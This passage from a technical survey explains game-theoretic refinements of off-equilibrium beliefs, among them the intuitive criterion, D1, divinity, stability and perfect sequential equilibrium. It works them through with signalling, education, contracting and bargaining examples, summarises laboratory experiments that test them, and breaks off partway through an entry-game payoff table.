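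The two treatments had the same payoffs for suppliers but different payoffs for retailers. In the high-price treatment, for example, a retailer who received the low price earned 83 from two units and 85 from three if its rival had bought one unit at the high price. If its rival had bought two units at the low price, it earned 55 from two units and 31 from three. Buying two was therefore optimal unless the retailer was more than 92% sure that its rival had received the high price. The table shows the range of ω that supports each equilibrium:

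| | Low-price treatment | High-price treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Low-price equilibrium | 0 to 0.81 | 0 to 0.16 |
| High-price equilibrium | 0 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.92 |

Suppliers chose the high price for 12% of their offers in the low-price treatment and for 72% in the high-price treatment. In the last five rounds, these figures were 8% and 92%. Retailers who received the high price bought a unit 25% of the time in the low-price treatment and 93% of the time in the high-price treatment.

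In the second half of the experiment, 74% of groups played one of the two equilibria. Among those groups, the rules predicted the right equilibrium this often:

| Rule | Both treatments | Low-price treatment | High-price treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest set of beliefs | 94% | 99.6% | 90% |
| Passive or wary beliefs | 54% | 99.6% | 10% |
| Symmetric beliefs | 46% | 0.4% | 90% |

The overall figures for the older rules reflect the design, because each of these rules makes the same prediction in both treatments, while the new rule agrees with passive beliefs in one and with symmetric beliefs in the other. The more important result is that behaviour changed with the retailers' payoffs as the new rule predicted. There were only 12 independent sets of participants, six in each treatment. The new rule's advantage over symmetric beliefs is statistically significant at the 5% level, but its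 advantage over passive beliefs is not (*p* = 0.07).

It is less clear whether the rule explains why people behaved as they did. After the last round, Eguia and colleagues asked the 48 retailers in each treatment which price they would expect their rival to receive if they received a low or a high price. In the low-price treatment, 30 expected a low price in both cases, the passive belief when low prices are the norm. In the high-price treatment, 20 expected their rival to receive the same price as they did, and 17 held the corresponding passive belief, expecting a high price in both cases.

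So the retailers in the high-price treatment held different beliefs, but most could still have agreed on what to do. A retailer who thought their rival had probably received the high price could still sensibly buy two units at the low price, because buying three was better only if they were more than 92% certain of this. This fits the idea that an equilibrium is more robust if it works for many beliefs. However, the answers are weak evidence because participants earned nothing for accuracy and did not report probabilities.

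Eguia and colleagues say they have no theory of how people form these beliefs and did not show that people follow the rule for the reasons that motivate it. They recommend it only when there is no good basis for assuming a particular belief. They expect it to work less well when the competing equilibria have similar amounts of support, but they did not test this in either treatment. They designed the rule for a model of elections in several districts, where it performed reasonably well in the laboratory. They leave open whether it would work in other kinds of games.

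### Secret contracts in the laboratory

An earlier experiment cast doubt on the idea that everyone holds the same kind of belief. Martin, Normann and Snyder (2001) had a supplier make secret offers to two retailers, each specifying a quantity and a fixed fee. Industry profit reached a maximum of 100 if the retailers sold one unit each (the monopoly outcome) and was 72 if they sold two units each (the Cournot outcome). Passive beliefs predict the Cournot outcome, and symmetric beliefs predict the monopoly outcome.

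Neither prediction fitted well. Profit averaged about two thirds of the maximum. The most common offer was the Cournot quantity of two units, but at a fee above 36, which was the most a retailer could earn from them if its rival also sold two. Retailers often refused. When contracts were public, or when the supplier and one retailer were a single firm, the market usually reached the monopoly outcome.

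To explain the results, Martin and colleagues suggested that each retailer has symmetric beliefs with some probability and passive beliefs otherwise. If symmetric beliefs are not too common, the supplier offers the Cournot quantity at a high fee and risks refusal. A retailer may pay more than 36 because its rival might refuse, in which case its two units would sell for 100. At a fee of 45, for example, a retailer is indifferent if its rival accepts with probability 55/64, or about 86%. Eguia and colleagues reply that this explanation has little predictive power because nobody knows in advance how common each belief is. They add that no group in the experiment played an equilibrium, which makes the data a poor test of rules for choosing between equilibria.

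A later experiment let people talk before the supplier made its offers. Moellers, Normann and Snyder (2017), in *Communication in vertical markets*, recruited 285 participants for 16 sessions of 15 rounds each, using the same market. The offers themselves remained secret, and nobody had to keep a promise made in the chat. These were the averages:

| Communication | Total quantity offered | Industry profit | Supplier's profit | Retailers' profit |
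|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.68 | 68.3 | 45.3 | 23.0 |
| Supplier chats privately with each retailer | 2.98 | 82.5 | 51.1 | 31.4 |
| Choice of private or open chat | 2.55 | 87.4 | 46.2 | 41.2 |
| Open chat among all three | 2.41 | 89.5 | 42.5 | 47.1 |

The total offer came closer to the monopoly quantity of 2 as the conversation became more open. Standard theory allows such talk to have no effect, because a supplier could promise restraint and then make a secret deal. Moellers and colleagues suggest that it might work because it could persuade retailers to hold symmetric beliefs and because some people may dislike breaking an explicit promise. It also let retailers bargain, which would explain why they received most of the extra profit. The experiment cannot separate these effects.

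Open chat made symmetric beliefs more accurate. The supplier offered both retailers the same quantity and fee 55% of the time without chat, 76% with open chat, and 39% when it talked to each retailer privately.

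## Judging an unexpected offer by who would gain from it

In the hidden-quality offer, a bad offer gives the proposer 1 if the responder accepts it and 0 otherwise, while staying out always gives 2. A bad offer is therefore worse than staying out, whatever the responder does. A good offer gives the proposer 3 if the responder accepts, so a proposer who expects acceptance has a reason to make one. A responder who thinks an unexpected offer was deliberate should therefore conclude that it is good and accept it. The proposer can foresee this and will make a good offer, so this reasoning rules out "stay out, reject".

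Consistency ignores payoffs, so it doesn't lead to this conclusion. The argument above assumes that the proposer knew the payoffs and chose the offer without expecting rejection. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. It depends on how the responder interprets the surprise, since a responder who thought the proposer had made the offer by mistake could still suspect that it was a bad one.

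The same argument works if chance sets the quality and only the proposer learns it. A proposer with a bad product can get at most 1 from an offer, so only a proposer with a good product could gain. The argument therefore also rules out the equilibrium in which neither type makes an offer, however rare good products are.

### The intuitive criterion

In many games, no move is bad for a type in all circumstances, so simple dominance rules nothing out. We may still be able to rule out a type by comparing the most it could get from the unexpected move with what it gets in equilibrium. Game theorists call this comparison equilibrium dominance, and Cho and Kreps (1987) built the intuitive criterion on it in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*.

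Take a sequential equilibrium of a signalling game and a move that no type makes in it. The test has two steps:

1. For each type, find the highest payoff the move could bring, considering every reply that would be optimal for the responder under some belief. Exclude the types for which this is less than their equilibrium payoff.
2. Suppose the responder gives the excluded types zero probability. If some remaining type would then gain from the move, even with the least favourable reply that such a belief could justify, the equilibrium fails.

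Cho and Kreps illustrate the criterion with the beer–quiche game. The proposer is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. The responder sees the breakfast but not the type, and decides whether to start a duel. The responder wants to duel if the proposer is more likely to be weak than strong. The proposer gets 1 for eating the preferred breakfast, which is beer for the strong type and quiche for the weak type, and 2 for avoiding a duel:

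| Proposer's type | Beer, no duel | Beer, duel | Quiche, no duel | Quiche, duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In one of the two sequential equilibrium outcomes, both types have quiche, and in the other, both have beer. Either way, the responder learns nothing from the breakfast, so he still thinks the proposer is strong with probability 0.9 and does not duel. Both types stay with the same breakfast because the responder would duel after seeing the other one, believing that the proposer was probably weak. Consistency allows this belief in both cases.

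The quiche equilibrium fails the intuitive criterion. The weak type gets 3 in equilibrium and could get at most 2 from beer, so step 1 excludes it. The strong type gets 2 in equilibrium and could get 3 from beer. A responder who sees beer must therefore believe that the proposer is strong. Given that belief, the responder should not duel, so the strong type gains by switching to beer.

The beer equilibrium passes this test. The strong type gets 3 in equilibrium and could get at most 2 from quiche, while the weak type gets 2 and could get 3 from quiche. A responder who sees quiche must therefore conclude that the proposer is weak, and duels. The weak type would then get only 1 from switching, so it stays with beer.

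### When every type could gain

The intuitive criterion excludes a type only if that type could not gain under any reasonable reply. Suppose chance sets the product's quality and only the proposer learns it. The proposer still gets 2 from staying out and 0 from a rejected offer, but now gets 4 from an accepted offer if the product is good and 2.5 if it is bad. The responder's payoffs are unchanged.

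In the equilibrium where neither type makes an offer, both types would gain from an offer that the responder was sure to accept, so the intuitive criterion excludes neither type. The responder may still believe that an offer is bad and reject it, so the equilibrium passes the criterion.

The two types would not be equally tempted, however. If the responder accepts with probability *y*, the offer is worth 4*y* to the good type and 2.5*y* to the bad type. The good type gains if *y* is above 0.5, but the bad type gains only if *y* is above 0.8. A stricter test, which Cho and Kreps call D1, uses this difference. Write *u*(*t*, *r*) for what type *t* gets from the unexpected move if the reply is *r*, and *u**(*t*) for its equilibrium payoff. D1 excludes type *t* if there is another type *t*′ such that, for every reply *r* that is optimal under some belief,

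*u*(*t*, *r*) ≥ *u**(*t*) implies *u*(*t*′, *r*) > *u**(*t*′).

In the example, the good type would strictly gain from making an offer whenever the bad type would at least break even. Under D1, the responder must therefore believe that an unexpected offer comes from the good type and accept it, so the equilibrium without offers fails.

Divinity, which Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel proposed in 1987, draws a weaker conclusion from the same comparison. It requires only that the offer not make the good type less likely relative to the bad type. If the prior probability of good quality is 0.9, the responder must still give it at least 0.9 after an offer and therefore accepts, as under D1. If the prior is 0.3, divinity allows the responder to keep that belief and reject, so the equilibrium without offers survives divinity but not D1.

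When the prior is 0.3, the equilibrium that passes D1 has the good type always making an offer and the bad type making one with probability 3/7. An offer is then equally likely to come from either type, the responder accepts 80% of the time, and the bad type is indifferent between making an offer and staying out.

D1 makes the responder completely certain of the proposer's type based only on which type needs the lower acceptance probability, however small the difference. If the good type needed an acceptance probability of 0.79 instead of 0.5, D1 would still require the responder to be sure that the offer came from the good type. Yet a proposer who was unsure how the responder would reply might easily make the offer with either product.

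Banks and Sobel also defined universal divinity, which, like D1, requires the responder to assign probability only to the types most inclined to deviate. Cho and Sobel (1990), in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, identified a class of signalling games in which exactly one outcome is universally divine. These tests appeal to applied researchers in large part because they can make such sharp predictions.

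### Deriving the tests from trembles

These tests can be added to sequential equilibrium, but they also follow from a stricter use of trembles. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, asked which equilibria are self-enforcing and listed three conditions that seemed necessary: backwards induction, iterated dominance and invariance. Invariance means that redrawing the game tree should not change the solution if the players' real strategic options stay the same. Their solution is a stable set of equilibria. Roughly, a set is stable if every way of adding small trembles to the players' complete plans leaves an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller set has this property.

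Dilmé's sequentially stable outcomes must also survive every vanishing tremble. They are easier to work with because the trembles apply to single actions and behaviour need only be almost optimal.

The quiche outcome fails under trembles that make the strong type much more likely than the weak type to have beer by mistake. If the weak type has beer only by mistake, beer is strong evidence of strength. The responder then does not duel after beer, so the strong type prefers beer to quiche. The outcome could survive only if the weak type chose beer often enough to make the responder willing to duel. But the weak type gets close to 3 from quiche and at most 2 from beer, so it will not choose beer.

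The beer outcome survives even the trembles least favourable to it. With a prior of 0.9, the responder is willing to duel after quiche if the weak type chooses quiche at least nine times as often as the strong type. If the weak type's mistakes are frequent enough to reach that ratio, the responder duels and neither type wants quiche. If they are too rare, the weak type can deliberately choose quiche just often enough to reach it. The responder is then indifferent and duels about half the time, so the weak type gets 2 from either breakfast and is willing to choose quiche, while the strong type still prefers beer.

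Trembles thus have the same effect as the tests. A type that could gain from the unexpected move can offset an inconvenient pattern of mistakes by making the move on purpose, but a type that could only lose from it cannot. Dilmé uses this to prove more generally that if an action is not optimal in any sequential equilibrium with a given sequentially stable outcome, the outcome remains sequentially stable when the action is removed from the game. This is because the outcome has to survive every tremble, including those that make the action far rarer than any other mistake, which has almost the same effect as deleting it.

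Every finite game has at least one sequentially stable outcome. In signalling games, every such outcome passes the intuitive criterion and D1, so there is always an outcome that passes both. Every game also has a stable set, but when payoffs are tied, the equilibria in one set may have different outcomes. Kohlberg and Mertens also found a game with a stable set that contains no sequential equilibrium. These differences disappear in signalling games with generic payoffs, where the outcomes of stable sets are exactly the sequentially stable ones.

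Stability can also rule out equilibria that pass all the simpler tests. One of Dilmé's examples has two equally likely types, X and Y, and two messages, one free and one costly. The responder picks a number between 0 and 1 and wants it to match the probability that the type is Y. Type X wants a number of at least 1/3, and type Y wants one between 1/4 and 3/4. In one equilibrium, both types send the costly message and the responder picks 1/2.

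D1 cannot exclude either type after the free message, because some replies would attract only X and others only Y. Suppose Y is much more likely than X to send the free message by mistake. The responder would then pick a number close to 1, which suits X. X therefore starts to send the free message on purpose, until the responder's number falls to about 1/3 and X no longer gains. But 1/3 suits Y perfectly, so Y would rather send the free message too. The costly equilibrium is therefore not sequentially stable. In the only sequentially stable outcome, both types send the free message.

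### An objection to holding the equilibrium fixed

Cho and Kreps admitted that their criterion was "not completely intuitive", and discussed an objection they credited to Joseph Stiglitz. Zeng explains the objection using a version of Spence's education model. Workers have a productivity of 1 or 2, which employers cannot see. Education level *m* costs a low-productivity worker *m* and a high-productivity worker *m*/2, and adds nothing to productivity. Competition makes employers pay each worker a wage equal to their expected productivity.

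If 10% of workers have low productivity, there is an equilibrium in which nobody gets any education and everyone earns 1.9. In another, high-productivity workers choose education level *m* = 1, which is just enough to stop the others from imitating them. They earn 2 and keep 1.5 after the cost of education, while low-productivity workers earn 1, so everyone is worse off than in the first equilibrium.

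The intuitive criterion nevertheless rejects the first equilibrium. Suppose a worker unexpectedly chooses *m* = 0.15. Even at a wage of 2, a low-productivity worker would keep 1.85, less than the 1.9 available without education. A high-productivity worker would keep 1.925. The employer should therefore infer high productivity and pay 2, which makes the deviation worthwhile for a high-productivity worker.

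Stiglitz objects that this reasoning is incomplete. If high-productivity workers choose 0.15, then workers without education must have low productivity, and employers should pay them 1 instead of 1.9. Low-productivity workers would then prefer to choose 0.15 as well. But if everyone chooses 0.15, employers should pay 1.9 for it, which leaves high-productivity workers with 1.825, less than the 1.9 they would have had without deviating. The criterion changes the employer's belief about workers with a little education but not the belief about workers with none, although the two are connected.

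The criterion's predictions are hard to accept when low-productivity workers are very rare. It predicts that high-productivity workers will keep 1.5 if even one worker in a million has low productivity, but they would keep 2 if none did.

The objection is weaker in the beer–quiche game. If the strong type switches from quiche to beer, anyone who still has quiche must be weak and will face a duel. The weak type would then get 1 from quiche and 2 from beer, so it switches too. This leads to the beer equilibrium, in which both types have beer and the responder still does not duel. The strong type gets 3 there instead of the original 2, so it still gains from switching.

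### Where the fixed beliefs might come from

One way to defend the tests is to suppose that the equilibrium describes long experience. If employers have seen thousands of workers without education, of whom 90% had high productivity, one unusual worker gives them no reason to revise that figure. Battigalli and Catonini (2022), in *The Epistemic Spirit of Divinity*, work out what players must believe for such reasoning to make sense. In their model, both players expect the same distribution of types, messages and replies, and this is common knowledge. The responder also believes that the proposer's expectations do not depend on the proposer's type, and tries to explain any surprise without giving up these assumptions.

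Every divine equilibrium outcome fits these assumptions, but so do some that are not divine. Battigalli and Catonini give an example in which a good or bad student, with equal probability, can stop after a bachelor's degree or go on to a master's or a doctorate. An employer then assigns the student to position 1, 2 or 3. Better positions pay more, and the employer wants to put a bad student in position 1 whatever their degree. In the equilibrium under examination, both types stop at the bachelor's degree and get position 1, which is worth 0 to them. These are the student's payoffs from two of the alternatives:

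| | Master's, position 1 | Master's, position 2 | Doctorate, position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good student | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Bad student | −3 | 1 | 1 |

The employer would put an unexpected master's graduate in position 1, but divinity does not allow this. A good student gains from a master's degree if the probability of position 2 is above 1/2, while a bad student gains only if it is above 3/4. The employer must therefore think a master's graduate is at least as likely to be good as bad, and at those odds position 2 is the better choice.

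But suppose the employer thinks that the student expected a master's degree to lead to position 2 and a doctorate to position 3. A good student with these expectations would take the doctorate, for a payoff of 4. A bad student would be indifferent between the two degrees. The employer can then reasonably conclude that someone who stopped at a master's is bad. Divinity doesn't account for this explanation because it is applied to each unexpected message separately, without regard to what else the proposer could have done with the same expectations.

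Another defence is that unexpected moves sometimes occur because inexperienced people try things out. *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (2019) models this. Newcomers do not know how others behave, but they know enough about others' payoffs to rule out replies that would never make sense. Patient newcomers experiment, and everyone learns from what they personally observe.

In a population where most people have quiche, for example, a strong newcomer might try beer, hoping to get a payoff of 3, but a weak one who knew that quiche was safe would have no reason to. Responders who see beer would therefore mostly be meeting strong proposers. They would also be right to keep their old belief about quiche, because such experiments are rare.

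The learning model supports the intuitive criterion more firmly than it supports divinity. Its long-run outcomes all belong to a class of equilibria that is stricter than the intuitive criterion but includes every divine equilibrium. Learning can produce every outcome in a narrower class, whose members are all universally divine, but this class is empty in some games.

### Comparing whole equilibria

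Other game theorists accept Stiglitz's objection and interpret an unexpected move as part of another equilibrium. In *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*, Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993) argue that some of the earlier tests have problematic logical foundations, and propose undefeated equilibrium instead. Suppose no type sends a particular message in one equilibrium, but some types send it in another. If all those types do at least as well in the second equilibrium and one of them does better, the responder should assume that the message came from them. The second equilibrium defeats the first if the responder's belief about the message in the first conflicts with this assumption.

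With 10% low-productivity workers, the equilibrium without education survives and the one with costly education does not. With 60%, the reverse is true, because the wage without education is 1.4 and high-productivity workers do better by separating and keeping 1.5.

In the beer–quiche game, however, both equilibria are undefeated. Both types choose beer in the beer equilibrium, but the weak type is worse off there than in the quiche equilibrium, so the beer equilibrium does not defeat the quiche equilibrium.

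Zeng's persuasive selection is a more recent attempt to deal with such conflicts. It tests whether the types that prefer the alternative equilibrium would lead the other types to switch too. In the beer–quiche game, the weak type would follow the strong type to beer, because choosing quiche would then reveal weakness. Zeng calls this process unraveling, and calls one equilibrium more persuasive than another if it can attract all the senders of some message in this way.

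In a second education example, high-productivity workers have only a little to gain. Workers have a productivity of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, and an education level of *m* costs *m* divided by the worker's productivity. If nobody gets education, everyone earns 2.10. In a partial-pooling equilibrium, low workers get no education, while medium and high workers share a level of about 1.69 and earn 2.69. After the cost of education, medium workers keep 1.85 and high workers 2.13.

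High workers slightly prefer partial pooling, while medium workers prefer that no one gets educated. But if the high workers get educated, only low and medium workers remain uneducated, and their wage falls to 1.36. Medium workers then do better by getting educated too, so partial pooling is more persuasive.

The criteria make these selections in four of the games Zeng compares. In the last, the "hiding game", both types and the responder would benefit if both types sent the same message and continued the game, but the game also has an equilibrium in which both types end it immediately.

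| Game | D1 | Undefeated | Most persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer–quiche | Beer | Beer and quiche | Beer |
| Two worker types, 10% low | Full separation | No education | No education |
| Three worker types | Full separation | No education and partial pooling | Partial pooling |
| Hiding game | End and continue | Continue | Continue |

D1 does not help in the hiding game because it relies on one type wanting to reveal itself, and here both types want to stay hidden.

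Zeng proves that in a broad class of signalling games like the education model, the most persuasive equilibrium is the one that gives the highest type its highest payoff, with ties broken in favour of the next type down. Outside that class, there may be no most persuasive equilibrium or more than one, and the comparisons can form a cycle. The method also assumes that players can move from one equilibrium to another by reasoning about it, which is a demanding assumption for people who have experienced only one of them.

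### Contract offers from an informed firm

The same tests apply when the unexpected move is a complicated offer, such as a contract. In *The Informed Principal with Agent Moral Hazard*, Clark (2021) gives an example in which a firm offers an employee a contract. The project's quality, θ, is 2 or 4 with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. The employee chooses an effort level *e*, which costs the employee *e*²/2 and produces an expected profit of θ*e*. The contract gives the employee a share *s* of the profit and a payment *t*, which is negative if the employee pays the firm. The firm's expected payoff is θ(1 − *s*)*e* − *t*.

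In one equilibrium, both types of firm offer the employee the whole profit in return for a fee of 5. The employee learns the quality only after accepting, and then chooses the efficient effort. The project is worth 2 to the employee if quality is low and 8 if it is high, so its average value just covers the fee.

Now suppose the firm unexpectedly offers half the profit for a fee of 1.5. An employee who keeps half the profit chooses an effort of half the expected quality, which is 2 at most. These are the firm's highest possible payoffs from the offer:

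- If quality is low, 2 × 1/2 × 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, which is less than 5.
- If quality is high, 4 × 1/2 × 2 + 1.5 = 5.5, which is more than 5.

Only the high-quality firm could gain, so the employee should infer that quality is high, accept the offer and choose an effort of 2. The original equilibrium therefore fails the intuitive criterion. A high-quality firm can prove its quality by keeping a stake in the profit, because the stake is worth more to it than to a low-quality firm.

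Clark uses a related test called payoff-plausibility. An equilibrium fails the test if some type of firm could offer a contract that would benefit that type and hurt every lower type, provided the employee responded as if the firm were of that type. The test is equivalent to the intuitive criterion when there are two types, but usually much stronger when there are more than two.

If each contract must fix *s* and *t* in advance, only one pair of payoffs survives in the example, with the low-quality firm getting 2 and the high-quality firm 4. The high-quality firm gives up half the profit and charges no fee. If the firm can instead offer a menu and choose from it after the employee accepts, it can charge up to 1 more, whatever the quality. The employee then loses if quality is low but gains enough to make up for it if quality is high. The surviving pairs of payoffs now range from 2 and 4 to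 3 and 5.

Stiglitz's objection applies here too. The test rejects an equilibrium that pays both types 5, but none of the surviving outcomes pays either type more than 5, and the low-quality firm gets less in every one of them.

### Testing the refinements in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (1990), Banks, Camerer and Porter used six games to test successively stricter refinements. Each game had two equally likely types of proposer and two competing equilibria, only one of which met the stricter standard. Participants tended to reach the more refined equilibrium in the games testing sequential equilibrium, the intuitive criterion and divinity, but not in those testing two stronger conditions, universal divinity and "never a weak best response". They clearly preferred it again in the last game, which tested stability.

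The proposers' payoffs suggest a possible reason for this pattern. The table gives the payoffs to the two types in five of the games:

| Refinement tested | Less refined equilibrium | More refined equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | 2 and 1 | 3 and 2 |
| Intuitive criterion | 3 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| Universal divinity | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Never a weak best response | 3 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
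| Stability | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 |

The more refined equilibrium paid both types more in the games testing sequential equilibrium and stability, but less in the game testing universal divinity. Participants may therefore have pursued higher payoffs instead of reasoning about which type would deviate. The intuitive-criterion game is better evidence for a refinement, because neither equilibrium paid both types more. Banks and colleagues found no single rule that explained the proposers' behaviour.

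Later experiments tested the two explanations against each other. In *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets*, firms knew more than investors about their own value and could burn money to signal it. Equilibrium dominance often predicted badly when another sequential equilibrium paid firms more. The results depended on how much a more valuable firm could earn by signalling successfully, and investors based their bids mainly on what firms had done in earlier rounds.

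In *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, Schmidt and Buell (2014) compared the intuitive criterion with undefeated equilibrium. One participant managed a firm, knew whether its market was big or small, and chose how many stores to open. Another acted as an investor, who saw the number of stores and valued the firm. The intuitive criterion predicts that a manager with a big market will open more stores than would otherwise be best, to prove that the market is big. Undefeated equilibrium predicts that managers with big and small markets will open the same number when this is better for both.

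Undefeated equilibrium predicted choices better than the intuitive criterion did, especially among participants who said they understood the game well, and managers who followed it received higher payoffs from investors. Choices also depended on details such as the selling price, which neither theory explains. The result is a problem for applied work, where the intuitive criterion is much more popular. Schmidt and Buell report that by the end of 2013, Cho and Kreps's article on the intuitive criterion had 2,630 citations, compared with 230 for the article that introduced undefeated equilibrium.

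Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt suspected that the way participants form beliefs in the early rounds could also steer them towards a less refined equilibrium, and confirmed this in experiments. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* reports that their account of belief formation correctly predicts which way people switch between strategies, but not how quickly. A model in which people also respond to the payoffs their strategies have earned, or would have earned, predicts the speed better.

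## When play continues after a surprising offer

In bargaining, the responder can reject an offer and make a counteroffer. The responder decides how much to ask for based on what they inferred about the proposer from the first offer, so a belief formed after one surprising offer can affect the rest of the negotiation.

### Taking every surprise as a sign of weakness

Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. Player 2 is either patient or impatient, and player 1 does not know which. The impatient type is in a weaker bargaining position than the patient type because it will concede more to settle quickly.

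Suppose player 2 makes an offer that neither type makes in equilibrium. If player 1 concludes that player 2 is weak, player 1 should reject the offer and hold out for more. This prospect deters both types from making unexpected offers. Bikhchandani (1992), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information*, calls such beliefs "optimistic conjectures" because player 1 assumes player 2 is the type that is easier to bargain with. Bargaining models in which the informed player makes offers often have many sequential equilibria, and these conjectures support most of them.

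In a two-round example, a proposer and a responder divide 100 in whole numbers. The proposer demands an amount, and the responder either accepts or makes a counteroffer in the next round. If the proposer refuses the counteroffer, an arbitrator gives each player 50 one round later. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a payment by 0.8 for the responder and a strong proposer, and by 0.4 for a weak proposer. The proposer is weak with probability 1/4, and only the proposer knows which type they are. Indifferent players accept.

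A weak proposer accepts a counteroffer of 20, because waiting for 50 is worth 0.4 × 50 = 20. A strong one holds out for 40. The responder can therefore offer 40 and be sure of keeping 60, or offer 20 and keep 80 if the proposer is weak. If the proposer is strong, an offer of 20 leads to arbitration, which is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 to the responder. With *w* as the probability that the proposer is weak, the lower counteroffer is better if

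80*w* + 40(1 − *w*) > 60, or *w* > 1/2.

The belief about the first demand thus determines the counteroffer, which in turn determines which demands the responder should accept:

| Responder's belief after the demand | Counteroffer | Value of rejecting | Highest demand accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly weak | 20 | 0.8 × 80 = 64 | 36 |
| Weak with probability 1/4 | 40 | 0.8 × 60 = 48 | 52 |
| Certainly strong | 40 | 0.8 × 60 = 48 | 52 |

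Either type of proposer can guarantee itself 36 by demanding it, because the responder accepts that demand under any belief. A rejected demand is worth only 32 to a strong proposer and at most 16 to a weak one. Both types therefore choose the highest demand that the responder will accept. Because they make the same demand, the responder learns nothing from it and accepts no more than 52.

Every demand from 36 to 52 is possible in equilibrium. Suppose both types demand 44, and the responder would take any other demand as proof of weakness. The responder would then reject a demand of 50 and counteroffer 20, which is worth 8 to a weak proposer. A strong proposer would refuse the counteroffer and wait for the arbitrator, which is worth 32. Both types do better by demanding 44. The belief is consistent because the weak type can tremble much more often than the strong type.

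The players agree at once in all 17 possible outcomes, so the outcomes differ only in how the pie is divided. In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) point out that uncertainty about patience need not prevent an efficient agreement, because the players can trade at a price between their known valuations. Uncertainty about whether there are any gains from trade always causes some inefficiency.

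Rubinstein addressed the multiplicity of equilibria by studying a narrower class, which he called bargaining sequential equilibria. He proved that there is typically only one, and that it depends on player 1's initial belief about player 2's type. His chapter *Choice of conjectures in a bargaining game with incomplete information* also examines how the bargaining outcome depends on what players infer from unexpected moves.

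Bikhchandani returned to Rubinstein's model and ruled out optimistic conjectures by imposing monotonicity restrictions on off-path beliefs. In the two-round game, such a restriction could require that a higher demand never make the proposer seem more likely to be weak. If both types were meant to demand 44, the responder would have to accept an unexpected 52, so only the equilibrium with a demand of 52 would survive.

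### Asking which types would gain

Grossman and Perry (1986), in *Perfect Sequential Equilibrium*, proposed a more general restriction. After an unexpected offer, the responder looks for a set of types that would gain from the offer if the responder believed it came from exactly that set. For a set *K*, the test has three steps:

1. Suppose that the offer came from a type in *K*, and keep the prior odds among those types.
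2. Find the responder's best reply to that belief, including how play would continue.
3. Check whether the types that would gain, compared with their equilibrium payoffs, are exactly those in *K*.

If one or more sets pass, the responder must hold the belief that goes with one of them. If none passes, the responder may hold any belief. The full definition also covers indifferent types. In longer games, the responder repeats the test after each surprise, starting from the belief held just before that surprise.

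Take the equilibrium in which both types demand 44, and consider an unexpected demand of 50:

- If *K* contains both types, the responder still thinks the proposer is weak with probability 1/4 and accepts. Both types gain, so this set passes.
- If *K* contains only the weak type, the responder rejects, and the weak type loses.
- If *K* contains only the strong type, the responder accepts, but the weak type gains too, so the set is too small.

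The responder must therefore keep the prior belief and accept 50, so the equilibrium fails. The intuitive criterion would not rule it out, because both types could gain from the higher demand. The same argument eliminates every equilibrium with a demand below 52. The equilibrium with a demand of 52 survives, because the responder would reject any higher demand, whatever their belief.

If the prior probability of weakness were 3/4 instead of 1/4, rejecting would be worth 56 to the responder, and the surviving demand would be 44. As in Rubinstein's theorem, the outcome depends on the initial belief.

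In a companion article, Grossman and Perry applied perfect sequential equilibrium to a seller and a buyer who alternate offers without a time limit. Only the buyer knows the gains from trade. Under weak assumptions, there is at most one such equilibrium. The seller names a price, and a buyer with large gains accepts it. A buyer with moderate gains makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. A buyer with small gains makes an offer that they know the seller will reject, and the process starts again. By accepting delay, this buyer shows that they have little to gain from a quick sale.

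The concept's main weakness is that some games have no perfect sequential equilibrium. The education model behind Stiglitz's objection, with 10% low-productivity workers, is an example if workers can choose any amount of education. Consider the unexpected level of 0.15 again, this time in two equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Set that passes | Wage | High-productivity workers | Low-productivity workers |
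|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets education | High only | 2 | 1.925 instead of 1.9 | 1.85 instead of 1.9 |
| High-productivity workers choose *m* = 1 | Both | 1.9 | 1.825 instead of 1.5 | 1.75 instead of 1 |

No equilibrium survives. If the two types share any education level, an offer at a slightly higher level attracts only the high-productivity workers. If they separate completely, an offer at a low level attracts both types.

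### Can a responder stop being certain?

When a game continues after a surprise, the responder may see evidence that contradicts the first inference. Some models rule out a change of mind by imposing a support restriction. The support of a belief is the set of possibilities to which it gives positive probability. The restriction requires the support at each information set to lie within the support at every information set before it. Once a type has probability zero, its probability must therefore stay at zero. Game theorists also call this restriction "never dissuaded once convinced".

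The restriction makes long games easier to solve, because the responder can treat a revealed type as known from then on. But consistency does not imply it. In the two-round bargaining game, suppose that a weak proposer makes an unexpected demand with probability ε and a strong one with probability ε², so the responder becomes certain of weakness and offers 20. A strong proposer refuses 20, as its strategy prescribes, while a weak one refuses by mistake with small probability *r*. After a refusal, the odds of weak to strong are

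(1/4 × ε*r*) / (3/4 × ε²) = *r* / (3ε).

If *r* is ε², these odds go to zero, and the responder switches from being certain of weakness to being certain of strength. This is possible because the proposer knows its type, so the second tremble does not cancel. The switch is also sensible, since a weak proposer should have accepted 20. (In this game nothing depends on the final belief, but it would matter if the players went on bargaining.)

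Madrigal, Tan and Werlang (1987), in *Support Restrictions and Sequential Equilibria*, used an example to explain why equilibria that obey the restriction often fail to exist. A small entry game shows how this can happen. An entrant is weak or strong and can sell its technology or launch a product. After a launch, it can stay small or expand. The incumbent sees each step, and if the entrant expands, chooses whether to fight. The incumbent wants to fight a strong entrant and ignore a weak one. The entrant's payoffs are:

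| Entrant's type | Sells | Launches, stays small | Expands, ignored | Expands, fought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
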